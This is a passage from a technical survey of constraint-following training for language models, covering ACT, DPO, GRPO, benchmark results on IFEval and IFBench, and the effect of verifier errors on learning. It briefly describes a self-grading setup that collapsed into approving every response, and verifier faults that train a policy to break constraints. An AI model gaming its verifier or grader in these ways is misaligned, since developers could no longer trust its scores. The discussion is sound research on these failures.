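| 3 | 2 | 74.6 | 33.6 |

Training worked much better when the preferred response satisfied two or three more constraints than the rejected one, rather than just one more. This gap also mattered more than the quality of the preferred response. With the same gap, pairs whose preferred response broke a constraint trained the model about as well as pairs whose preferred response was perfect. This is useful for hard prompts, where perfect responses are rare.

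These results also suggest that trade-offs between constraints do little harm here. When the scores are 3 and 2, the rejected response may well satisfy a constraint that the preferred one breaks, which is impossible when the scores are 4 and 3 because the preferred response satisfies all four constraints. Yet the two kinds of pair performed almost identically. Small gaps must therefore be weak for another reason, perhaps because little of the difference between the two responses has to do with the constraints.

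A further experiment by Kim and colleagues supports that idea. They built other pairs by tree search, which extends a partial response in several directions, so both responses in a pair share the same opening. When the two responses scored 4 and 3, tree search raised the IFEval result from 76.7 to 79.6. When they scored 4 and 1, it made almost no difference (79.2 and 79.5). Kim and colleagues concluded that the gain doesn't usually justify the extra computation. Mixing pairs with large and small score gaps only sometimes beat using large gaps alone.

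Harder training prompts didn't help. With the gap held at three, training on four-constraint prompts gave 79.7 on IFEval, compared with 77.8 for six-constraint prompts. The model trained on four-constraint prompts did better even on test prompts with six constraints, scoring 14.3% compared with 12.3%. Gains from sampling more responses levelled off at about 32 per prompt.

Much of the improvement came from using the rejected responses. On one dataset, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the IFEval score from 71.7 to 74.8, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 78.7. These experiments all used an 8-billion-parameter model and exact checks, so the best gap could differ for a larger model or a noisy judge.

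### Making the difference on purpose

Developers can deliberately produce a worse response by changing the instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MuSC* that a model's responses to the same instruction often differ too little to make good preference pairs. They therefore split the instruction into its constraints, drop some at random, and have the model answer both the full and reduced versions. They label the response to the full instruction as preferred and the other as rejected.

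No verifier checks the result, and an example in the paper shows the risk. The full instruction is to write a four-line poem about night without mentioning the moon or stars. The preferred poem begins "Moonlight glows on still lakes". It is still better than the rejected poem, which has only three lines and mentions stars, but training on this pair also teaches the model to write about moonlight when the user has forbidden it. A text search for "moon" would have caught the error.

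*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines altered instructions with verification. A language model changes one constraint in an instruction so that the acceptable responses to the new instruction include all those to the old one, partly overlap with them, or don't overlap at all. Separate code then checks responses against every constraint, and a preferred response must satisfy all of them.

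For example, the original instruction might require at least 100 words and the altered one at most 50. A 40-word response is rejected for the first instruction and preferred for the second, while a 120-word response gets the opposite labels. The policy can't succeed by always favouring longer responses, so it has to use the instruction.

DPO on 12,000 ordinary pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on 108 held-out IFEval prompts from 71.2% to 75.7%, while DPO on the same number of cross-instruction pairs raised it to 90.7%. The test favored this method because the training prompts were the rest of IFEval and used the same kinds of constraint. Accuracy was 82.2% when the training prompts came from IFBench's training set instead. Removing the pairs with no overlap reduced accuracy most, from 90.7% to 82.9%.

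### Labels for answers to related questions

Labelling gets harder when a constraint covers several prompts, because ACT's rule engine compares combinations of answers. Each answer in the combination with the fewest conflicts becomes the preferred answer to its prompt.

Suppose a passage says that heavy rain caused a landslide, that the power failed during the landslide, and that an evacuation followed. The policy gives these answers:

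| Question | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| What happened before the landslide? | rain | evacuation |
| What happened during it? | power failure | power failure, evacuation |
| What happened after it? | rain | rain, evacuation |

The first samples for "before" and "during" are right. Both answers for "after" wrongly include the rain. Two samples for each of three questions give 2³ = 8 combinations, and the engine counts a conflict whenever two answers share an event:

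| Before | During | After | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | power failure | rain | 1 |
| rain | power failure | rain, evacuation | 1 |
| rain | power failure, evacuation | rain | 1 |
| rain | power failure, evacuation | rain, evacuation | 2 |
| evacuation | power failure | rain | 0 |
| evacuation | power failure | rain, evacuation | 1 |
| evacuation | power failure, evacuation | rain | 1 |
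| evacuation | power failure, evacuation | rain, evacuation | 3 |

The fifth combination is selected because it has no conflicts, although it puts the evacuation before the landslide and the rain after it. Training would therefore favor "evacuation" over the correct answer, "rain", for the first question, because both answers to a different question were wrong. The label for "during" is correct.

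A less strict rule would score each answer by the average number of conflicts over all the combinations that contain it. For the first question, "rain" and "evacuation" would tie at 1.25 conflicts each and yield no label. The preference for the "during" question would still be correct, with 0.75 conflicts for the preferred answer and 1.75 for the other. But for the "after" question, the rule would still prefer "rain" to "rain, evacuation", even though the latter is at least half right. Agreement between answers can correct occasional mistakes, but not a mistake that the policy makes in every sample.

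The same question of which answer should change arises in recent work on consistency. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that what it says about its own behaviour predicts what it does. If the model states that it refuses a certain kind of request but then complies, the consistency score is low. The score rises equally whether the model starts refusing or states a more permissive rule, so consistency alone doesn't determine which of these happens.

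*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains a judge so that its verdict on a whole set of rules agrees with its verdicts on the separate rules. The separate verdicts come from a frozen copy of the model, with two samples per rule, so training can raise the reward only by changing the overall verdict. This works only to the extent that the frozen verdicts are right. Fine-tuning on consistent examples had worked poorly in preliminary experiments, partly because the model was so often inconsistent that generating such examples took a lot of compute.

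*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) adds a second source of evidence, which is how well the model can predict each label from the others. It searches for a set of labels that are predictable in this way and don't contradict one another. For example, the set can't rank response A above B and also B above A. Consistency rules out trivial sets of labels that would be easy to predict, while predictability helps choose among the many consistent sets. In the landslide example, predictability should favour answers that fit the meanings of "before" and "after" that the model has already learned, so it would help less if the model had learned them wrongly.

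### ACT's losses

A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. Suppose the policy currently gives "person, artist" a probability of 0.2 and "person, painter" a probability of 0.3. The verifier scores the first 1 and the second 0.

ACT adds two losses, both taken from RRHF. The fine-tuning loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the highest-scoring response, here −log 0.2 = 1.61. Reducing it makes "person, artist" more likely. The ranking loss compares every pair of responses with different scores:

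max(0, P(lower-scoring response) − P(higher-scoring response)).

Here the ranking loss is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Once "person, artist" becomes the more probable of the two, the ranking loss is 0 and no longer affects training, but the fine-tuning loss still does.

For scores that vary continuously, such as summary relevance, Wang and colleagues also use the size of the gap. They multiply the fine-tuning loss by the winner's CSR, so a poor winner counts for less. They also use the CSR gap as a margin in the ranking loss, which then becomes

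max(0, P(lower) − P(higher) + CSR gap).

With a gap of 0.05, the loss in the example would be 0.15, and it would reach 0 only when the better response was more probable by 0.05. A larger difference in quality therefore requires a larger difference in probability. The probability of a long response is far too small to compare in this way, so RRHF uses the average log-probability per token.

### DPO on the same pair

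DPO compares the policy with a frozen copy of itself from before training. Let π be the policy's probability for a response and π₀ the frozen copy's, with y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))]).

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly the loss responds to differences from the frozen copy.

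At the start, the policy and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. The rejected response's higher probability does not affect this loss. Suppose training raises "person, artist" from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers "person, painter" from 0.3 to 0.2. With β = 1, the expression inside σ is log 1.5 − log 0.67 = 0.81, and the loss falls to 0.37. ACT's ranking loss would now be 0 without a margin, but DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses, with a gradually shrinking gradient.

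DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If "person, artist" fell from 0.2 to 0.15 while "person, painter" fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the loss would be even lower, at 0.20, although the good response had become less likely. ACT's fine-tuning loss counteracts this drop. Standard DPO also doesn't account for the size of the score gap, so developers who care about it have to filter the pairs beforehand.

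The whole response gets one label, even if a single word broke the constraint. Huang and colleagues therefore weight each token in DPO by comparing the model's uncertainty about it under the full instruction and under the reduced one. A token the model is confident about only under the full instruction gets more weight in the rejected response and less in the preferred one. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) raises the same problem for reinforcement learning, where a single reward for the whole response leaves unclear which part earned it.

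### GRPO on a group

GRPO needs no pairs. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If the group consists of "person, artist" and "person, painter", the rewards are 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. With two more failures in the group, the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If every response gets the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

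Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. To keep each step small, GRPO removes the incentive to change a response's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%. In the example, the probability of "person, artist" could rise from 0.2 to about 0.24, and that of "person, painter" could fall from 0.3 to about 0.24, before the policy samples new responses. In practice, implementations apply this limit to each token.

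For the three responses that satisfied five, four and none of the constraints, partial credit (the average) gives advantages of +0.93, +0.46 and −1.39, while all-or-nothing credit (the minimum) gives +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Partial credit therefore trains the policy to write more responses like the second, even though it breaks a constraint. All-or-nothing credit trains the policy to avoid the second response as strongly as the third, which satisfied none.

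Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how large the differences between scores were. A group with scores of 1 and 0.8 produces the same advantages as a group with scores of 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean removes the distinction between a bonus and a penalty. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* allows for bonus criteria that add reward when satisfied but carry no penalty when omitted. In GRPO, adding 0.2 when a criterion is met produces the same advantages as subtracting 0.2 when it isn't, because the two schemes differ only by a constant that is subtracted with the mean.

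### Why GRPO did better than DPO

Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods using the same prompts, constraints, and verification functions. They started from two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one that had also been trained with DPO on general preferences.

| Starting model | Test | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | IFEval | 76.9 | 85.8 |
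| Supervised fine-tuning only | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | IFEval | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO's lead on IFEval is too large to be chance. Its lead on IFBench could be, since that test has only 300 prompts.

The DPO and GRPO runs differed in their training responses as well as their loss. For DPO, five other models wrote the responses, and each pair contained one that satisfied every constraint and one that didn't. For GRPO, the policy generated 16 responses per prompt throughout training. GRPO therefore used many more constraint-check results, and these reflected the mistakes the policy was making at the time.

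The DPO pairs may also have taught the policy to imitate a model's style rather than satisfy constraints. If a Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a Yi model wrote the rejected one, the two also differ in style, and DPO can reduce its loss by learning that difference. The five models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts. Of the responses that satisfied every constraint, 54% answered prompts with one constraint and 2% answered prompts with five.

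*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates the loss from the source of the responses by comparing DPO on a fixed set of pairs with online DPO, which keeps drawing new responses from the policy. Online DPO did much better than the fixed version and slightly better than GRPO, both on tasks with checkable answers and on general requests scored by a reward model. Most of AutoIF's best results also came from online DPO.

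Fresh responses from the policy are therefore the most likely explanation for most of the gap, and the GRPO formula itself probably contributes little. As some evidence against this, *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier studies in which online DPO closed much but not all of the gap with PPO, GRPO's predecessor.

A policy's own responses aren't always the best training data. In the experiments by Li, Sun and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO on fixed pairs averaged 62.4 over four tests, compared with 57.5 for online DPO. The much stronger DeepSeek v3.1 wrote the responses in the fixed pairs, while online DPO used only the small policy's own responses. Running online DPO on Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts would show how much of the gap they found between the two methods remains when both learn from the policy's own responses.

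### Training soft and hard constraints in separate stages

DPO and GRPO can also be used for different types of constraint. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, use preference training for soft constraints and then GRPO for hard ones. They argue that soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, should be judged by comparing responses, that hard constraints, such as valid JSON, need an exact check, and that a single overall score blurs the two. Their dataset has about 31,000 instructions, 70% of them in Chinese, with an average of 7.8 constraints each. Slightly more than half of the constraints are hard.

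In the first stage, each instruction has one preferred response and three rejected ones. A strong language model writes the rejected responses after the instruction has lost half of its soft constraints, lost all of them, or had all of them reversed. The loss extends DPO from one rejected response to several. If r is β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the frozen copy's, the preferred response's share is

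e^r(preferred) / (e^r(preferred) + the sum of e^r over the rejected responses),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this share. With four responses and an untrained policy, the share is 1/4. With a single rejected response, the formula is the same as DPO's.

In the second stage, the policy generates its own responses and is trained with GRPO, where each response's reward is the fraction of hard constraints it satisfies. Hong and colleagues suggest an all-or-nothing reward as future work.

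They compared this with training on both kinds of constraint together, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| DPO on all constraints | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| GRPO on all constraints | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| DPO, then GRPO, both on all constraints | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| Preferences for soft, then GRPO for hard | 87.0 | 44.2 |

Separating the constraints added 2.5 points on IFEval and 3.1 on IFBench compared with applying the same two methods to all constraints. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the benefit of separation is plausible but not certain. The extra rejected responses account for some of the gain, since the full method scored 85.0 on IFEval and 42.2 on IFBench when limited to one rejected response per instruction.

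The policy also learned more than soft constraints in the first stage. That stage alone raised the IFEval score from 69.4 to 79.4, although IFEval contains only hard constraints. The preferred responses came from much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues had checked that these responses also satisfied the hard constraints. The policy was therefore probably learning to satisfy both kinds by imitation before the second stage began.

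## What the training achieves and how far it carries over

### ACT's first tests

Wang and colleagues first tested ACT on Falcon-7B-Instruct, an openly licensed model with 7 billion parameters. They froze the model and trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, so a user could keep several adapters and load the one trained for the constraints they need. On three tasks, they compared ACT with ordinary fine-tuning on human labels.

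For entity typing, fine-tuning and ACT used the same 1,000 sentences from the FIGER dataset, but only fine-tuning used human labels. ACT's F1 score came close to fine-tuning's, and its answers followed the list and the hierarchy just as often. This is surprisingly good for two rules that let so many wrong answers through. Falcon could probably already identify roughly what each name referred to, and mostly needed to learn to answer with types from the list.

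For summarization, Wang and colleagues trained on 1,000 news articles with BERTScore-Recall as the verifier, then tested each method on 100 other articles. In the table, BERTScore and ROUGE-L compare each summary with a human-written one. ROUGE-L counts the words that both texts contain in the same order. Three annotators also judged whether each summary agreed with its article (0 or 1) and rated how informative and coherent it was (1 to 5). "Reranking" means sampling several summaries and keeping the one with the highest verifier score. The ACT and fine-tuning rows also include reranking.

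| Method | Labels | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Consistent | Informative | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon alone | 0 | 42.8 | 10.7 | 0.54 | 2.78 | 2.93 |
| Constraint in the prompt | 0 | 55.5 | 12.8 | 0.63 | 3.06 | 3.21 |
| Reranking | 0 | 58.9 | 13.6 | 0.56 | 2.87 | 3.07 |
| ACT | 0 | 65.1 | 15.7 | 0.68 | 3.12 | 3.35 |
| ACT after warm-up | 100 | 68.6 | 18.2 | 0.65 | 3.20 | 3.44 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,000 | 68.2 | 18.2 | 0.68 | 3.24 | 3.40 |
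| Human-written summaries | | | | 0.81 | 3.66 | 3.81 |

BERTScore overstates ACT's performance because the training verifier used nearly the same metric. The human ratings are better evidence, and they also show ACT about level with fine-tuning. With 100 test articles, each consistency figure has a standard error of up to 0.05, which is too large to distinguish the three trained models on consistency. Annotators judged even the human-written summaries inconsistent with the article almost a fifth of the time, so a model trained to imitate those summaries will learn some of their errors.

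For the temporal questions, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Falcon on 1,000 labelled examples, then applied ACT to 1,000 unlabelled groups of three questions. ACT added 2.4 points of macro-F1, which averages the scores of the separate questions, and 5.5 points of micro-F1, which pools all the answers before scoring. Fine-tuning on another 1,000 labelled examples helped more than ACT did, as expected with such a weak constraint. Wang and colleagues did not run a control with randomly chosen preferences, which would show how much of ACT's gain came from the no-overlap rule and how much from extra practice on the task.

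The fourth experiment tested whether a constraint learned on one task carries over to another. Wang and colleagues used the extractiveness constraint to train Falcon to extract entity names, details of voice commands, or both, and then tested it on finding the words that name an event.

| Trained on | Event answers copied from the input |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.8% |
| Voice commands | 67.7% |
| Entities | 73.9% |
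| Both | 76.2% |

The habit of copying clearly carried over. But this experiment measured only the constraint satisfaction rate, which blank answers can also raise, so we can't tell whether the model found more of the right words.

### Asking for the constraint, or enforcing it

A model can satisfy a constraint without being trained on it. The user can state the constraint in the prompt, or the software that generates the response can enforce it.

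For entity typing, spelling out the rules in the prompt raised Falcon's CSR but not its F1. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the several hundred extra tokens made the prompt harder to understand. Prompting worked much better for summaries, where adding the sentence "Your summary should be relevant to the input document" produced between 64% and 82% of ACT's label-free gain, depending on the human rating. Current models also follow prompts far better than Falcon did. Training therefore makes most sense for constraints that a model still violates when the prompt states them.

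Constrained decoding enforces the constraints during generation. Before each token, the software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a valid response to zero. In the earlier Frida Kahlo example, the policy had written "person," and gave "artist" a probability of 0.6, "painter" 0.3 and "athlete" 0.02. Blocking "painter" leaves "artist" with about 97% of the remaining probability, so the answer is almost certainly right.

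Blocking can also force a mistake. With the six-type list from earlier, the right answer for a sentence about the Danube is "location" alone. If the policy has already written "location,", it might give "river" a probability of 0.9, "city" 0.06 and "country" 0.03. The list has no "river", and a valid answer can't end in a comma, so the software has to choose "city" or "country", which makes the answer false even though it satisfies both rules.

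Constrained decoding also needs a constraint that code can track token by token. Code can do this for a label list or a JSON schema, but not for relevance. For relevance, a developer can sample several complete responses and keep the best one. If a single response passes a check 60% of the time, at least one of four passes 97% of the time, but every request takes four times the compute to generate. When the single-response pass rate is only 5%, sampling four raises it to just 19%. Training raises the pass rate of each response, and the compute it takes isn't repeated for every request.

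In Wang and colleagues' summarization test, reranking Falcon's samples improved the automatic scores but hardly changed the human ratings. For entity typing, they instead corrected invalid answers after generation. This improved every method, but it helped models trained with ACT or on labels much less, since they had already learned most of what the correction supplied. Training and enforcing constraints on the output work well together, and a developer will want both when other software has to read the output, because a trained model still fails sometimes.

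### The human work that remained

ACT needs no human judgement of each response, but people still supplied several things:

| Task | Labelled warm-up examples | Solved examples in each prompt | Source of the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity typing | 0 | 5 | The dataset's types and their hierarchy |
| Summarization | 0 or 100 | 0 | An existing similarity scorer |
| Temporal questions | 1,000 | 3 | Hand-written rules about conflicts |
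| Extraction | 0 | 5 | One line of code |

The warm-up for temporal questions used as many labelled examples as there were unlabelled groups, so that experiment shows what checking can add to labels, but not whether it can replace them. People also had to choose the constraints, which took some knowledge of each task, such as knowing that the answers to "before" and "after" questions shouldn't overlap.

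Later projects spread this work over far more data. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new training constraints with their verification functions and added them to IFEval's 25. In most experiments, they attached these 54 types to between 60,000 and 100,000 existing prompts, so each type applied to well over a thousand prompts.

### Do models learn to follow new constraints?

IFEval is a weak test of whether the skill generalizes, because developers often train on the same 25 kinds of constraint. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues found that models with high IFEval scores often did poorly on IFBench. Even GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

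They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with GRPO on their 54 types, starting from the version already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench: counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench: format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench: words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench: sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The finished Tülu 3, which had been trained by reinforcement learning on IFEval's kinds of constraint, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. The paper reports the new model's IFBench score as 45.9 in its introduction but 44.6 in its results tables. The new model lost a point or two in mathematics and general knowledge, and more in judged response quality.

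Not all of the IFBench constraints are unseen, however. One of them, which requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, is also among the 29 used for training. Others are close relatives of training constraints. One training constraint requires a single palindrome, while its IFBench counterpart requires ten. Another has the model copy a span of characters, while IFBench has it copy a span of words. Some resemblance was intended, since Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training constraints to cover basic skills such as copying and counting. The gains are too broad to come from a few duplicates, but they show only that the skill carries over to related constraints, not that the model can follow arbitrary ones.

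The kind of training prompt probably matters too. In the comparison of GRPO and DPO described earlier, the same starting model reached only 30.6 on IFBench. That run used only the 31,751 prompts for which another model had already satisfied every constraint, and these were mostly easy.

### What helps the skill carry over

Several of Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments changed one feature of the training data at a time.

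**Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. This may be because the reward adds up the results of the separate checks, so a prompt with more constraints gives more information about each response.

**Familiar constraints.** In one series of runs, each run used the 29 new constraints plus 5 to 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many IFEval constraints were included. Training on a particular constraint therefore helps mainly with that constraint.

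**Ranges of values.** Many constraints contain a number, such as "at most N sentences". A model trained with N from 20 to 40 and tested with N from 1 to 20 did consistently worse than one trained and tested on the same range. A model that had learned to count sentences should manage both ranges, so part of what it learned was tied to particular values. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the matching range, and often better.

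**Missing categories.** Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models with one category of constraint left out at a time. Leaving out length or keywords hurt the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or format barely changed it. The starting model already satisfied 94% of the format constraints, compared with 69% of those on length, so it had little left to learn about format. The small effect of leaving out format is therefore weak evidence that skill in one category spreads to another.

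**Starting model.** The last comparison started from base models, which had only been pretrained, and from models that already followed instructions.

| Starting model | IFEval after training | IFBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 88.2 | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, built on that base | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 87.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, base | 70.4 | 46.6 |
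| OLMo 2, instruct | 74.5 | 44.6 |

The base models did worse on IFEval but better on IFBench in all three families. Pretraining alone probably doesn't explain this, because the base models also used a template that told them to reason before answering, and they could write up to 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup. Reasoning lets a model draft a sentence, count its words and try again, which should help with an unfamiliar constraint. Even after this training, the base models weren't finished assistants. The Qwen base model solved only 15% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 83% for the trained Tülu 3.

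Training on single requests also carried over to conversations. In the multi-turn version of the tests, the model must rewrite an answer it has already given to satisfy a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7 on this version of IFBench after training only on single requests, and 68.6 after training only on rewrites. Training on both gave the best scores, 72.9 on the multi-turn version and 54.8 on single requests.

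### From rubrics to checkable constraints

Training on hard constraints seems to carry over less easily to soft ones. When Peng and colleagues trained a model on hard constraints alone, its score on a broad test of constraints fell.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) provides recent evidence for the opposite direction. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which built the training data. Experts wrote professional and personal requests, each with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-6.1 Sol graded the responses. The policy was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token.

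The reward was (c + 0.5a) / 1.5, where c is the share of criteria that the response meets, and a is 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. A response that meets nine of ten criteria gets 0.6, and one that meets all ten gets 1. Responses therefore get some partial credit, about 0.07 for each of the first nine criteria they meet, but meeting the tenth adds 0.4.

| Test | Graded by | Before | After |
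|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3 | 35.5 |
| AdvancedIF | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6 | 58.3 |
| IFBench | Code | 72.3 | 76.8 |
| MultiChallenge (conversations) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.3 | 66.6 |

All four gains are statistically significant. The test graders also differed from the training judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, so the gains can't come only from the policy learning to score well with that judge. The IFBench result is the most informative because IFBench grades responses with exact code, while the training rewards came from a judge model reading rubrics.

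Scores on MultiChallenge improved as much as those on ComplexConstraints, the test closest to the training data, even though the training used only single-turn requests. Mehta and Chen compared the answers side by side and found that the original model often answered the latest message but dropped a requirement from an earlier one. The trained model met these earlier requirements more often. Training on long requests with many criteria probably also teaches the model to keep track of everything the user has asked for across a conversation.

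This method brings back some of the human work that ACT removed, because an expert has to write a rubric for every request. But the same rubric works for any number of responses to that request, so the method still takes less labour than collecting human preference labels.

### How developers use constraint checks

Developers of large models now routinely use constraint checks alongside other rewards. The most detailed account is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

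Ai2 used verifiers at two stages. First, another model, QwQ-32B, wrote responses to prompts with constraints, and Ai2 did supervised fine-tuning on only the responses that passed the checks. In a small trial, adding up to 100,000 examples from one such set raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4, compared with 48.8 for ordinary conversations. Filtering another model's responses is therefore an effective use of a verifier on its own.

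Verifiers then supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. About 30,000 of the 105,000 prompts came from Pyatkin and colleagues' training data, and responses to these received an all-or-nothing reward. The other prompts covered mathematics, programming and general chat. For the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, Ai2 sampled eight responses to each prompt before training and removed prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%.

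The scores of the 32-billion-parameter model show how much each stage contributed:

| Stage | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.9 | 37.0 |
| DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 |

The DPO stage paired a strong model's responses with a weak model's without checking constraints, and both scores fell slightly. Reinforcement learning more than made up for this. Its last 1,550 steps added 20 points on IFBench, and performance still hadn't levelled off. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) announcement, that extension took 21 days on 224 GPUs, which is about 113,000 GPU-hours. The run covered four domains, so some of the IFBench gain may come from better general reasoning, as Ai2 suggests.

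NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a separate stage of reinforcement learning for instruction following. NVIDIA found its existing synthetic dataset noisy, so it added Pyatkin and colleagues' data and 60,000 prompts that combined real user requests with IFEval's kinds of constraint. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA instead trained on all domains together, including instruction following and structured output, with 16 responses per prompt. There were so many domains that each contributed only a few examples to any batch, so NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialist models and had the main model learn from them.

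*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses NVIDIA's published training data for a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Of the 512 tasks in its test split, 139 involve instructions with constraints and 43 ask for JSON that fits a given schema. Code scores the responses to all of these tasks as 1 or 0. The JSON tasks are closer to what companies need than most of IFEval's constraints. They also show that training for valid structure is still worthwhile even when software could enforce it.

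*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains a separate expert model for each domain, including instruction following, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. Rules or test cases score responses on tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's responses and its grading.

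When Dash and colleagues tried this shared-network design without safeguards, it collapsed into approving every response. DeepSeek reports robust scoring, but it also uses a small set of human annotations, much as Dash and colleagues needed known verdicts to prevent the collapse. Finally, a single model learns from all the experts by matching their token probabilities on its own responses.

### Where the leading models stand

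IFBench scores have risen quickly since 2025. xAI's Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranking with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

Models' ranking on following complex instructions doesn't match their general ability. Ai2 (2026) reported in May that Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 was then near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained that following complex instructions overlaps little with coding and tool use, where developers concentrate their training, and rarely improves as a by-product.

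The results for smaller models support this explanation. After its extended training, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 68.1%, about ten points above the best of those Claude models, although the test settings may have differed. A high IFBench score is therefore better evidence that the developer trained the model for this kind of constraint than that the model is generally capable.

IFBench scores are weaker evidence of generalization than they were in 2025. Ai2 has published the 29 training constraints, and both Olmo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade were trained on them, so developers now routinely train on constraints similar to those in the test. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its index because it no longer separated the best models well enough.

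## How verifier errors change what the model learns

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR, concludes that the harm depends less on how often the errors occur than on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Training can produce a good policy despite a verifier that is often wrong, or collapse because of one that is almost always right at the start.

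### How random errors weaken the signal

A verifier's false-positive rate, a, is the share of violating responses it passes. Its false-negative rate, b, is the share of satisfying responses it fails. Suppose for now that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response satisfies the constraint.

If a pass earns a reward of 1, a satisfying response earns 1 − b on average and a violating one earns a. Let s be the share of the policy's responses that truly satisfy the constraint. The mean reward is then

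s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − a − b).

GRPO and many similar methods subtract the mean from each reward. On average, this leaves (1 − s)(1 − a − b) for a satisfying response and −s(1 − a − b) for a violating one. With a perfect verifier, the two values would be 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply the whole learning signal by one factor, known as Youden's index:

J = 1 − a − b.

For example, if 20% of responses satisfy the constraint and a = b = 0.1, J is 0.8. The average signal falls from 0.8 to 0.64 for a satisfying response and shrinks from −0.2 to −0.16 for a violating one.

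When J is 0, the verifier passes satisfying and violating responses equally often, so training pushes the policy toward neither. This happens when a verifier passes everything or decides by coin flip. When J is below 0, the verifier passes violating responses more often than satisfying ones, and training teaches the policy to break the constraint. One example is the faulty IFEval test whose checker required fewer than six uses of a letter when the prompt asked for at least six. For that prompt, a and b are both 1, so J is −1.

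GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses is then J/σ. In the example, the errors raise σ from 0.40 to 0.44, so the gap shrinks by 27% rather than 20%.

Rad and colleagues derive from this formula that random errors slow learning but don't change its final result, as long as J is above 0. Halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, treating unit test verdicts as correct and randomly flipping some of them. The table shows the share of new problems the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 steps.

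| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
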